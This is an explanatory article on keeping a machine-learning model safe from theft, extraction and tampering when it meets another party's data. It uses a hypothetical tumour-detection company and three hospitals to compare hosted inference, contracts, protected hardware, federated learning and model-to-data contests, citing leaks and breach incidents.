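# Protecting an AI model from theft and tampering when it runs on someone else's data

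## What can be stolen or altered when one party's model meets another's data

Protecting a machine-learning model from theft and alteration becomes hard when the model and the data it works on have different owners. For example, an outside company may build a model to detect fraud in a bank's transactions or to analyze a hospital's scans. The model and the data have to be on the same machine for the model to process the data. Sending the data to the company lets the company read it, while sending the model to the bank or hospital lets staff there copy or change it.

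Suppose a company has built a model for detecting tumours, and three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans that would improve it. The company wants to train the model on all 10,000 scans, then charge the hospitals to use it. The company is the model owner, the party that built the model and doesn't want it copied or altered. Each hospital is a data owner, a party that holds data on which the model is trained, tested or used. The host is the party that runs the machine where the model and the data meet, which can be the company, a hospital or a third party such as a cloud provider.

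*Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 140 works, gives several reasons why models end up on machines their owners do not control. Renting a cloud machine is often cheaper than buying one. Some uses, such as self-driving cars, need an answer faster than a distant server can return it. And a medical institution's security policy, for example, may forbid data to leave the building, so the model has to be brought to the data.

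### What the model owner has to lose

A model like the company's is a long series of arithmetic operations. It takes the brightness values of a scan, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and outputs a number such as the probability of a tumour. The numbers it multiplies by are the weights. The kinds of layers, their sizes and their connections make up the architecture. If *x* is the scan, θ the full set of weights and *f* the architecture, the output is *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*).

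Training is the search for good values of θ. The training program takes a scan whose correct diagnosis *y* is already known, runs it through the model and measures the error with a loss function ℓ. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇<sub>θ</sub> ℓ(*y*, *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*))

Here ∇<sub>θ</sub> ℓ, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.80, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, the new value is 0.78. The program updates all the weights this way, going through all the scans many times. During inference, the trained model processes a new scan once, and its weights stay fixed.

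A stolen weights file is valuable because nearly all the expense of a model lies in training. The research organisation RAND (2024) found that a thief who has the weights of one of the largest models needs only its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Someone who copies the tumour model likewise gets the benefit of 10,000 scans and their diagnoses without seeing any of them. The copy works as well as the original and can be trained further, while the company's own file stays where it was.

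Size helps protect the largest models, because their weights fill terabytes and a security team has some chance of noticing that much data leaving. A model for reading scans can be far smaller. One with thirty million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 120 megabytes and fits on a memory stick.

The company might want to keep several things secret, including the weights, the architecture and the training code. The architecture is harder to guard than the weights because it is a small piece of information that an engineer can memorize and that many colleagues need to know. The training code contains the settings of the training process and the methods for preparing the data, and Duy and colleagues count it as a trade secret in its own right. A thief gains something different from each. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026)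 write that a weights file gives "immediate, deployable capability", whereas stolen know-how gives the capacity to build models, but only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A rival imaging firm might well prefer the training code, while a hospital that only wants to stop paying for the model would take the weights.

A model's capabilities are the hardest secret to keep because every customer observes them. The company cannot sell tumour detection without showing which scans its model flags. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may also be able to infer parts of a model's architecture from its outputs and response times.

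### Copying, extraction and tampering

Model theft can mean either direct copying or model extraction. Direct copying means taking the weights from storage, memory or a network. Model extraction means rebuilding the model, or a close imitation, from its answers or other observable behaviour. The thief usually submits many inputs, records the outputs and trains a new model on the pairs. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. It is a common and legitimate technique when the original model's owner agrees to it, but without that agreement it is a form of extraction.

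An attacker can extract a model's capabilities with only the access that a customer has. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of using industrial-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Those models are very large and general, but Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, judge the danger more severe for smaller models, and sometimes for models whose training data is valuable and hard to obtain. A tumour detector is a smaller model, and its training data is both valuable and hard to obtain.

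The distinction matters because the defences differ. A customer can extract information through repeated queries even if the server room is locked. Limiting queries can help with that, but it doesn't stop a technician from copying files onto a memory stick.

Tampering is changing a model's weights, code, training updates or reported results without the model owner's consent. An altered tumour detector, for example, may then miss cancers while still carrying the company's name. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes tampering from theft in its standard vocabulary of attacks on AI. It classes extraction as a breach of the model's privacy, whereas "model poisoning", in which an attacker controls the model's parameters, can violate its integrity. NIST finds model poisoning most prevalent where several parties train a model together and where a supplier inserts malicious code into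 a model before delivery. A hospital could also damage a model without altering it directly, by feeding it deliberately mislabelled scans, which NIST classes separately as data poisoning.

### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Encryption can protect a model's weights file part of the time. The file passes through all three states of data that the Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry group, distinguishes: "at rest" in storage, "in transit" across a network, and "in use" while a processor works on it.

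If the company encrypts its file before sending it to the third hospital, an eavesdropper on the network gets only gibberish, and so does a burglar who steals the hospital's disk. But when a radiologist opens a scan, the program has to multiply the model's weights by the scan's brightness values, for example 0.5 by 200 to get 100. An ordinary cipher turns the 0.5 into random-looking bytes, and multiplying those by 200 gives a number unrelated to 100. So the program first decrypts the weights into the machine's memory, which requires the key. Both the key and the decrypted weights are then on a computer that the hospital runs, and an administrator with full rights can save the contents of its memory to a file.

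The scans are exposed in the same way when they go to the company. Attoresi writes in *Confidential computing*, a briefing for the European Data Protection Supervisor, that unauthorised people may read or modify data while a machine processes it in clear text. Encryption keeps out people who lack the key, but the host must have the key, or at least be able to use it, before the model can run.

There are two technical ways around this. One is a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates code and data even from the machine's operator. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as protection against system administrators and privileged host software, though not against all physical attacks. The other is homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted values to give correct results when decrypted.

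### Who might do it

The mildest adversary is an honest-but-curious host, the standard term, used by Mo and colleagues, for a party that carries out the computation faithfully but looks for whatever sensitive information it can find. A company acting as host can look at every scan the hospitals send, while a hospital acting as host can look at the weights, the architecture and any training code that came with the model. Checking the results won't expose such a host, because the results are correct. Models are also often poorly protected. Duy and colleagues cite a large study of phone apps with built-in models, in which 41 per cent left the model unprotected and 66 per cent of those that tried to protect it did so inadequately.

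A host that breaks the rules can read all of this and also alter it. A hospital could skip the costly training and return invented weights, or understate the model's accuracy before negotiating a price. Mo and colleagues point out that the company's central server doesn't control the training at each site and can't verify that a site did what it promised, and one faulty set of weights can make the combined model unusable. A rule-breaking host can also query its local copy without limit, though it would have little reason to, since it already has the weights.

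An honest company may have a dishonest employee, who can reach whatever the job gives access to. In January 2024, a model built by the French company Mistral appeared online without its permission. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer for leaking a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, VentureBeat reported. The tumour company is in a very similar position, because it hands its model to a customer in good faith and one person on the customer's staff could leak it.

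The model owner's own staff can do the same. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Linwei Ding was convicted of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for stealing thousands of pages of confidential information on Google's AI technology. The OECD's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets; Economic Espionage Charges Overturned* (2026) reports that a judge later overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit China, but the conviction for trade-secret theft stands. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

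An outside intruder starts with the least access, perhaps only a customer's ability to submit scans and read the answers, and has to break in for anything more. RAND lists 38 routes to a model's weights, from guessed passwords to armed break-in. One is the existence of additional, less secure copies, such as those at the three hospitals. An intruder can also use a model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted to about 40 companies, through an outside vendor's systems. A security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. The tumour company faces the same risk on a smaller scale, and each hospital it adds increases that risk by bringing in more machines and staff.

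### Protecting the data and protecting the model

Hospitals have mostly focused on protecting the data, because privacy law often rules out sharing patient records directly. The best-known method is federated learning, in which copies of the model go to several data owners and only the updated weights come back. The 10,000 scans can then stay in the three hospitals, but the model now sits on three machines the company does not control. Unless the local copies are encrypted and the updates combined securely, an attacker can alter, reconstruct or steal the model. In *Federated learning*, Horst, Loustalot and colleagues (2025), who include staff of the Swiss, Danish and US medicines regulators, still name theft of the shared model and model poisoning as the two major security threats.

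Specialists in medical imaging use "secure AI" to mean protecting the algorithms and "privacy-preserving AI" to mean processing data without revealing it. Federated learning by itself does much to keep data private but makes the algorithms harder to protect. Protecting the model can also protect the data, because weights retain traces of the training data, and researchers have reconstructed recognisable training images from them. A thief who copies the model from the first hospital may therefore obtain information about the third hospital's patients, so the hospitals have their own reason to want the model protected.

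The four arrangements in the table differ in what each party could steal or alter. "Reading the model" means reading its weights in plain form. Under all four, anyone who receives the model's answers can try to use them to extract the model.

| Arrangement | Usual host | Who can read the model | Who can read the scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stays home, data comes to it | The company, or a cloud provider it hires | The company and any cloud provider it hires | The hospital that sends them, the company and any cloud provider it hires |
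| Model goes to the data under contract | Each hospital | The company and every hospital that receives a copy | Only the hospital that holds them |
| Model goes to the data inside protected hardware | Each hospital, or a cloud provider | Only the company, as long as the hardware withstands attack | Only the hospital that holds them, provided the program inside the hardware does not pass them on |
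| Computation on encrypted values | Either side, or both jointly | Only the company, as long as the encryption holds | Only the hospital that holds them, as long as the encryption holds |

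## The case for keeping the model at home and bringing the data to it

The simplest way for the tumour company to keep its weights secret is never to send them to anyone. It runs the model on its own machines, or on cloud machines it rents, and the hospitals send it their scans. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers sell access to their strongest models this way. A customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the weights stay with the developer.

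A company that keeps the model on its own server has fewer machines to guard, and it can end a hospital's access by closing the hospital's account. If the hospital held the weights file, it could go on using the model after the contract ended. The company can also see how each customer uses the model, and may notice one that submits 50,000 scans in a week when it treats 200 patients. It can correct a fault in the model on its server, and all three hospitals will have the corrected version from the next scan onwards.

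Most kinds of tampering also become harder, because the hospitals never handle the weights and the company trains and tests the model itself. Mislabelled scans are still a danger, and so is copying the model through its answers.

### Pooling the scans for training

For training, each hospital exports its scans and diagnoses, removes the patients' names, encrypts the files and sends them to the company. The company decrypts them, puts all 10,000 in one collection and shuffles it. The training program then takes small batches from the collection and updates the weights after each one. A batch of 100 scans contains on average 10 from the first hospital, 30 from the second and 60 from the third. Over the whole collection, the program is minimising

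*L*(θ) = 0.1 *L*<sub>1</sub>(θ) + 0.3 *L*<sub>2</sub>(θ) + 0.6 *L*<sub>3</sub>(θ)

where *L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub> and *L*<sub>3</sub> are the average losses on the three hospitals' scans. Every scan counts equally, so the largest hospital has the most influence. If the model turns out to do badly at the first hospital, the company can raise that hospital's share of each batch and train again.

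The company's engineers can check the data much more easily when it is all in one place than when it is spread over several sites. They can look at the scans the model gets wrong and find any that were mislabelled. They can also find duplicates, such as a scan that a patient carried from one hospital to another, which would inflate the accuracy figure if one copy landed in the training set and the other in the test set. Having all the data together also lets them use any training method, including methods that compare scans from different hospitals and methods developed later.

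### Sending one scan at a time

Once the model works, a hospital can send it new scans one at a time. The hospital's software encrypts each scan before sending it and attaches a key that identifies the account. The company's server checks the key, decrypts the scan, computes *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) and returns a number such as 0.87. The hospital sees this number but none of the model's thirty million weights. The company can then store or delete the scan and the answer.

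Keeping the model at home protects its weights better than it controls who uses it, as the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview showed. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that a handful of people in a private Discord group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

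The group gained access to the model, but nothing in the account suggests that anyone copied the weights. The group used Mythos continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story. Being able to revoke access therefore helps little until the owner notices the intruder. Once Anthropic knew, however, it could shut the group out, whereas it could not have recalled a copied file. The tumour company would be in the same position if someone stole the first hospital's key.

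### What the hospitals have to accept

The model owner gets these benefits by having the data owners hand over their data, or at least a copy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in Europe and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in the United States set strict rules for storing and exchanging health records. Under both laws, a hospital needs a written agreement with any company that processes identifiable records on its behalf. The GDPR also requires further safeguards if the records go to a country whose data protection the EU has not recognised as adequate. The laws rarely forbid a transfer outright, but the company has to satisfy each hospital separately, and if the third hospital refused, the company would lose 6,000 of its 10,000 scans.

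Hospitals usually try to reduce the legal and ethical problem by de-identifying the records. They can anonymise them by deleting the name and other private details, or pseudonymise them by replacing those details with invented ones and keeping a separate look-up table. DICOM, the standard file format for medical scans, stores such details alongside the picture, and most hospital archives have software that removes them. The software is easy to use, but a small mistake, such as leaving in the name of the institution, may make an entire dataset identifiable.

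The picture itself can also identify the patient. An X-ray of a leg is hard to link to anyone, but a computer can reconstruct a face from a CT scan of the head. Researchers have re-identified patients at high rates from both medical images and tables of records. A hospital can cut the face out of each scan before sending it, but this alters the training data, which may make the model less accurate, and the patient may still be identifiable. Some data-mining companies reportedly sell re-identified records, which health insurers could use to avoid people with certain illnesses.

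Data can also be too large to move, though this is not much of a problem for the three hospitals. A CT scan of 300 slices, each 512 by 512 points at two bytes a point, takes up about 157 megabytes, more than the 120-megabyte tumour model. All 10,000 scans come to about 1.6 terabytes, which a line carrying 100 megabits a second would transfer in 35 hours. A national archive of ten million such scans would take about four years to transfer on the same line, while sending the model to the archive would take ten seconds.

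Data owners probably worry most about losing control once a second copy of their data exists. If a patient at the first hospital withdraws consent, the hospital can delete its own copy of the scan, but it has to rely on the company to find and delete every copy on the company's servers and backups. Even then, the trained weights may retain traces of the scan.

Copies also end up in places where nobody planned to keep them. In November 2026, Together AI, which runs models for customers on its servers, notified customers of an incident involving some of the prompts (texts submitted to a model) they had sent in June and July (*Security event*, 2026). According to the company's explanation, reported in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), it had saved samples of prompts in a private online repository for software testing. One of its AI coding agents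 then published a credential for that repository by mistake, and an intruder downloaded the samples. Together AI says it was authorised to collect the samples, but that did little to help customers after the theft.

### Promising to keep nothing

Vendors usually reply by promising zero data retention in the contract. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a news digest, defines this as the provider not routinely storing prompts and responses after processing a request. If the vendor deletes each scan as soon as it returns the answer, there should be no second copy to leak.

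A customer can't normally check such a promise, because a deleted prompt and a secretly stored one look the same from outside. The security company Dragos found a way to test it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported on 19 November that Dragos researchers had put traps in two million prompts and sent them to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a web link and working keys that appeared nowhere else, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. If someone opened the link or tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read.

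They found that intruders had been stealing data from three inference providers, companies that run models for others. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three providers knew until Dragos told them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention setting. As Moore put it, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". In the largest breach, the thief took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. The thief was evidently copying traffic as it arrived, so even a provider that deleted every prompt within a second would have lost these prompts.

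Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Sellers on an online marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected what customers sent. One planted key reached the marketplace through a different service that was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there. The Hacker News also reports that a Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention.

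OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many inference providers, acted on the findings within days. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry point for one model), some only as a precaution. The company said the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and it is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing providers. By 1 December it had not named the three providers it dropped.

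The Chinese developer MiniMax replied to OpenRouter's report on 24 November. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), MiniMax explained that a security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some incoming requests, including requests marked for zero retention, then logged the addresses and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax has switched the system off for the routes concerned and deleted the addresses, and says it found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties. If that is right, the zero-retention promise failed because nobody had exempted the protected requests from routine security monitoring.

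The Dragos findings aren't a failure rate for hosted models in general, because many of the problems arose at resellers and at companies running other developers' models. A hospital that sends scans straight to the tumour company's own servers avoids those intermediaries. But the traps only detect a thief who uses what he steals, so there were at least three breaches. A scan contains no password for a thief to try, so a hospital might never learn that someone had copied it.

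### Changing the terms

A vendor may also openly decide to keep more customer data than before. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customers' logs for its Fable model. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that by September large firms with sensitive work were demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use of hosted models. 李's *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用*, a Chinese-language summary of that report, describes three firms' responses. The software company Palantir stopped offering Fable through its platform and asked for a zero-retention commitment that Anthropic could not later withdraw. Nvidia limited Fable to less sensitive tasks, such as open-source software, and used its own models to monitor its supply chain. The consultancy Booz Allen barred staff from using Fable on its proprietary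 security software.

In September Anthropic began letting eligible customers apply to store the logs on their own servers, but it reserves the right to cancel the option. That right is central to the complaint, because a hospital that has built its routine around a hosted model is in a weak position when the terms change.

The dispute over OpenAI concerned information that its customers may not have thought of as their data. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that under their default business terms they don't train models on customers' inputs or outputs, but both collect some metadata (information about how customers use the service). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company uses some of this metadata to improve its models, including the one it used on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now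 encrypts AI inference*, notes that OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of that problem. This is well short of proof that it did, but the mathematician has no way to find out, and neither would a hospital that suspected its scans had improved a rival's product.

Two parts of the case for hosting also conflict with each other. The company wants to log what its customers do so that it can spot misuse and attempts to copy the model, but it has promised the hospitals that it will keep none of their data. Keeping that promise weakens this protection. If the company keeps nothing, it can watch requests as they arrive but can't go back through last month's scans to see whether a customer was extracting the model.

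### Making the vendor unable to look

On 16 September 2026 the Canadian AI developer Cohere added confidential computing, the use of trusted execution environments, to Model Vault, a service that runs Cohere's models on machines dedicated to a single customer. According to Kerner, the customer's data stays encrypted until it is inside a protected area spanning the main processor and the graphics chips that do most of the model's arithmetic. The model's answer leaves encrypted, and only the customer has the key. Cohere says that neither it, the cloud provider nor the operator of the machines can see the data. Model Vault customers pay nothing extra for this.

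The customer receives an attestation report with each answer, which is signed evidence of the hardware and software that handled the request. Cohere also plans to publish the software so that outside auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak anything. Kerner found it unclear whether the system checks itself for every request or only when the machine starts.

This is a much stronger assurance than a contract, but the customer still depends on the software inside the protected area. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) discloses that on 8 November an intruder could have observed requests on one of its servers, including those running in confidential mode. The intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, traces the flaw to code inside the protected area and adds that NEAR AI had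 never set the password meant to guard it. He also describes a breach at another provider that sells protected hardware, where the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. He argues that the hardware should have stopped that attack if used properly.

For single scans, a hospital could therefore reasonably accept a hosted model on these terms if it trusts the hardware and someone competent has examined the software. The same approach is harder to apply to pooling, because much of the value of pooling comes from letting the company's engineers check the scans for wrong labels and duplicates, which they can't do without seeing them.

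## The case for sending the model to the data under contract

If the third hospital won't let its scans leave the building, the company can send the model there. It gives the hospital the weights file and a program to run it, and the hospital signs a contract not to copy the model, pass it on or keep it after the agreement ends. The hospital can read the weights while the model runs, so the company relies on it to honor the contract.

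Many medical researchers think sending the model to the hospital under contract is better than exporting the scans. The scans stay on the hospital's own machines, which avoids creating second copies. More hospitals can also take part, because one that could never approve an export may approve running a program.

The hospital also has reasons to honour the contract. It would save a licence fee by copying the tumour model, but it would lose later versions and corrections and risk being sued and excluded from future research projects. It also couldn't openly sell the copy or publish results obtained with it. This reasoning is fairly convincing for a hospital that mainly treats patients. It is weaker for a university hospital with its own imaging start-up, and it may not apply at all to an individual employee, whose incentives differ.

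### Running a model on hidden data

The organisers of the DREAM Challenges, a series of open competitions in biomedical research, have tried this on a large scale. *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud* (Ellrott, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) reviews five of these contests and calls the method "model to data". The Digital Mammography challenge of 2016 and 2017 is the closest to the tumour company's situation. Teams wrote programs to predict from a screening mammogram whether a woman would be diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months. Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health provider, supplied the main collection, 640,000 images from 80,000 patients, on condition that the organisers did not give the images to the teams.

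Each team put its program in a container, a file that bundles a program with everything it needs to run, so it works the same way on any machine. A team could submit one container to prepare the images, another to train a model on them and another to make predictions. The organisers ran the containers in protected clouds and reported how well the predictions matched the diagnoses. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* reports that teams could not download or view the images, or interact with their programs while they ran. Many teams therefore trained a first version on public mammograms and used the hidden ones to refine it.

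The organisers also had to stop the images from leaving along with the results. A program that can read a scan can also copy it, a little at a time, into the log file that records the program's progress. Engineers need those logs to find out why a program crashed, so the organisers limited the size of the logs and checked them before returning anything to a team.

In seven months, 57 teams submitted 310 models to the contest. DREAM Challenges (2020) reported that no single algorithm outperformed the radiologists, but combining algorithms with radiologists' assessments was more accurate overall. Kaiser Permanente could hardly have signed a data-sharing agreement with each of 57 teams from around the world, so the contest is good evidence that more people can work on medical data when the data stays where it is.

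A later DREAM challenge, held at the University of Washington from September 2019 to February 2020, had stricter rules. Teams predicted which patients would die within 180 days of their last visit, using the university's health records on 1.3 million people. Each container first ran on records of invented patients, so the organisers could return full error messages without exposing anyone. Working containers then moved to a university computing environment with no internet connection, where they had ten hours to train and test a model. The teams got back only measures of accuracy. The best model scored 0.947, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who didn't about 95 times in 100.

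The teams didn't get their own trained models back. Withholding the models protects patients, because weights can retain traces of the records, but few companies would accept it. The tumour company wants the hospitals' scans so that it can get improved weights.

### Putting a neutral host in between

Because the organisers of the mammography challenge acted as intermediaries, the teams and Kaiser Permanente did not have to trust each other. The teams had to trust the organisers not to copy their programs, and Kaiser Permanente had to trust the organisers with the images. Ellrott and colleagues point out that the owners of different datasets may also see each other as competitors. This issue arose in a contest on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, for which both companies and universities supplied data.

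The tumour company could make a similar arrangement with a university research centre. The hospitals would place copies of their scans on the centre's machines, and the company would send its model there. Only one outside party could copy the weights, instead of three, and the centre has no imaging product to sell and no licence fee to avoid. The centre's accuracy figures would also be more believable. A developer that tests its own model has an interest in a high score, which Ellrott and colleagues call the "self-assessment trap", while a hospital negotiating a price has an interest in a low one.

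The drawback is that the scans still have to move, though to a centre and not to a vendor. The hospitals lose some of the control that made them prefer this approach, and an intruder at the centre could take both the model and all 10,000 scans. The University of Washington avoided the move by running the teams' containers in its own environment, but that made the data owner the host again.

### Training at three hospitals at once

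Federated learning trains one model on scans from all three hospitals without moving the scans out of them. The company's server sends the current weights to every hospital. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans, usually for one or more passes, and returns the changed weights. The server combines the three sets of weights into one and sends that out to start the next round.

The commonest way to combine them is federated averaging, which takes a weighted average of each weight:

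*w* = Σ<sub>k</sub> (*n*<sub>k</sub> / *n*) *w*<sub>k</sub>

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the value that hospital *k* returns, *n*<sub>k</sub> is its number of scans and *n* is the total. Suppose that after one round a particular weight is 0.20 at the first hospital, 0.30 at the second and 0.40 at the third. With 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans, the new shared value is

(0.1 × 0.20) + (0.3 × 0.30) + (0.6 × 0.40) = 0.02 + 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.35

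A plain average would give 0.30. The result is nearer to the third hospital's value because that hospital has more than half the scans. The server repeats this calculation for each of the model's thirty million weights.

It may seem surprising that averaging separately trained models gives a sensible model at all. The reason is easiest to see if every hospital starts from the same weights *w* and takes a single training step, using all its scans. The average is then

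Σ<sub>k</sub> (*n*<sub>k</sub> / *n*) (*w* − η ∇*L*<sub>k</sub>(*w*)) = *w* − η ∇*L*(*w*)

with *L*<sub>k</sub> and *L* as in the formula for pooled training. The right-hand side is exactly the step the company would have taken if it had pooled the scans.

In practice, each hospital takes many training steps before sharing its weights, because exchanging them after every step would be slow. Meanwhile, each copy drifts towards weights that suit the local scanners and patients, so averaging the copies no longer gives the same result as training on pooled data. Several methods are designed to limit this drift. For example, FedProx adds a penalty to the loss when a hospital's weights move far from the shared ones, and SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each hospital's steps.

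The traffic is manageable. A hundred rounds with the 120-megabyte tumour model would send 12 gigabytes to each hospital and 12 gigabytes back, compared with 157 gigabytes for the first hospital's scans alone.

But at the start of each of those rounds, the company sends every hospital the whole model. The first hospital contributes a tenth of the scans and receives the same thirty million weights as the third. After a hundred rounds it has received a hundred versions and could have saved any of them. The company could withhold the final average, but the hospital would still have the version from one round earlier, which is probably almost as good. Hospitals can also return poisoned updates, and the updates can leak information about patients, but the company has handed over its model even if nobody does anything wrong.

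### What federation costs in accuracy

A 2022 contest measured how much accuracy a model loses when it trains this way. Its organisers included the American College of Radiology, the US National Cancer Institute and the chip maker NVIDIA. *Fair Evaluation of Federated Learning Algorithms for Automated Breast Density Classification* (Schmidt, Bearce and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The task was to sort mammograms into four grades of breast density, which matters because dense tissue can hide a tumour. The organisers simulated three hospitals, with 22,964, 6,534 and 40,031 training images. Each had images from a different type of scanner, as real hospitals might.

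The organisers scored the models by linear kappa, which measures how closely a model's grades agree with the radiologists'. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and wrong grades get more credit the closer they are to the radiologists'. The winning entry scored 0.653 on the contest's test images, but 0.413 on 8,603 images from Massachusetts General Hospital, which had played no part in the training. A model trained centrally on data from the same clinical trial scored 0.468 on the hospital's images.

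Pooling the data was better by 0.055, while the winning model did 0.240 worse at an unfamiliar hospital. On these figures, a company should worry more about whether its model works on new scanners and patients than about whether it was trained in one place or three.

That comparison uses the best of seven finalists, though. On the outside images, the runner-up scored 0.357 and the weakest entry 0.116, although all the finalists had the same hidden data available. The winning team had started from a model already trained on similar images. It also kept a separate final layer for each site, so on the outside images it averaged the outputs of three models. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that the pretraining and the combination of models mattered more than the choice of averaging method. A skilled team can apparently get close to the results of central training, but federated averaging doesn't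 guarantee it.

The site with the fewest images did worst, with kappa on the test images averaging 0.47 across the seven finalists, against 0.63 and 0.66 at the other two sites. The tumour company's first hospital, which has a tenth of the scans, might have the same problem. The company could give that hospital's weights a larger share in the average, but its engineers couldn't look at the scans to find out what was going wrong.

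The arrangement also had practical drawbacks. A training run had to finish within eight hours, and the software for exchanging weights limited each message to 2 gigabytes, so some teams chose smaller models. The organisers had to do much of the debugging because the teams couldn't see the data on which their programs failed.

For many hospitals, however, the realistic alternative to federated training is to train only on their own scans. Schmidt and colleagues cite earlier studies of breast density, Covid-19 treatment and brain tumours in which federated models worked better on new data than models from a single institution. The loss of 0.055 against a pooled model matters little to a hospital that would never have shared its scans.

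### Relying on the people who hold the copies

Supporters of federated learning admit that it exposes the model. Trask and Prakash (2021) write for OpenMined, which develops open-source software for studying data without copying it, and they want to send algorithms to the data. Yet in *Towards General-purpose Infrastructure for Protecting Scientific Data Under Study*, they concede that even an ideal form of federated learning makes the scientist "divulge" the unfinished model to the data owner, and that in a competitive market scientists need some way to stop the data owner from taking advantage of this. They describe the existing systems as "high-touch, high-trust, high-expertise", and best suited to organisations that repeat one experiment for a long time with partners who trust them. That description fits three hospitals working with one company for years fairly well, but not a company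 selling to 300 hospitals it barely knows.

The leak of a Mistral model in January 2024 shows how such trust can fail. Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's openly available Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers. According to VentureBeat, the user "Miqu Dev" posted the files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on about 28 January, and a link appeared on the forum 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model used Mistral's prompt format and scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark.

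The leaked copy was quantised, meaning someone had rounded its weights to take up less space. If it had 70 billion weights, as its name suggested, they would fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each but only 35 gigabytes at half a byte, which would fit on an ordinary portable drive. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't ask for the model's removal. The files were still there when VentureBeat reported the story, and someone had already published an unquantised version.

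Mistral had chosen its customers, and this one presumably had more to lose than to gain from a leak. Its management therefore had a reason to be careful, but that did not stop an employee who, by Mensch's account, was merely over-enthusiastic. The watermark in the file could at best help to identify the copy afterwards. Mistral could take the loss lightly because the model was old and better ones were on the way, whereas the tumour company may have only one product. The leak became known only because the employee published the files. Nobody knows how many customers' employees have quietly kept a copy of a model, so one public leak is weak evidence of how often contracts fail.

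OpenAI normally keeps its weights on servers it controls, but it made an exception for the US nuclear weapons laboratories. It announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. By late August, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), Venado was running o3 on a classified network for researchers from Los Alamos and two other national laboratories.

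These accounts cover the delivery and the network, but not who has controlled the weights since. They leave open whether the files are encrypted on Venado's disks, which of the laboratory's administrators can read them, and whether OpenAI can inspect or remove them. The Los Alamos case shows that a leading developer will hand over its weights when a customer's data can't be moved, but it is weak evidence that a contract is enough to protect those weights.

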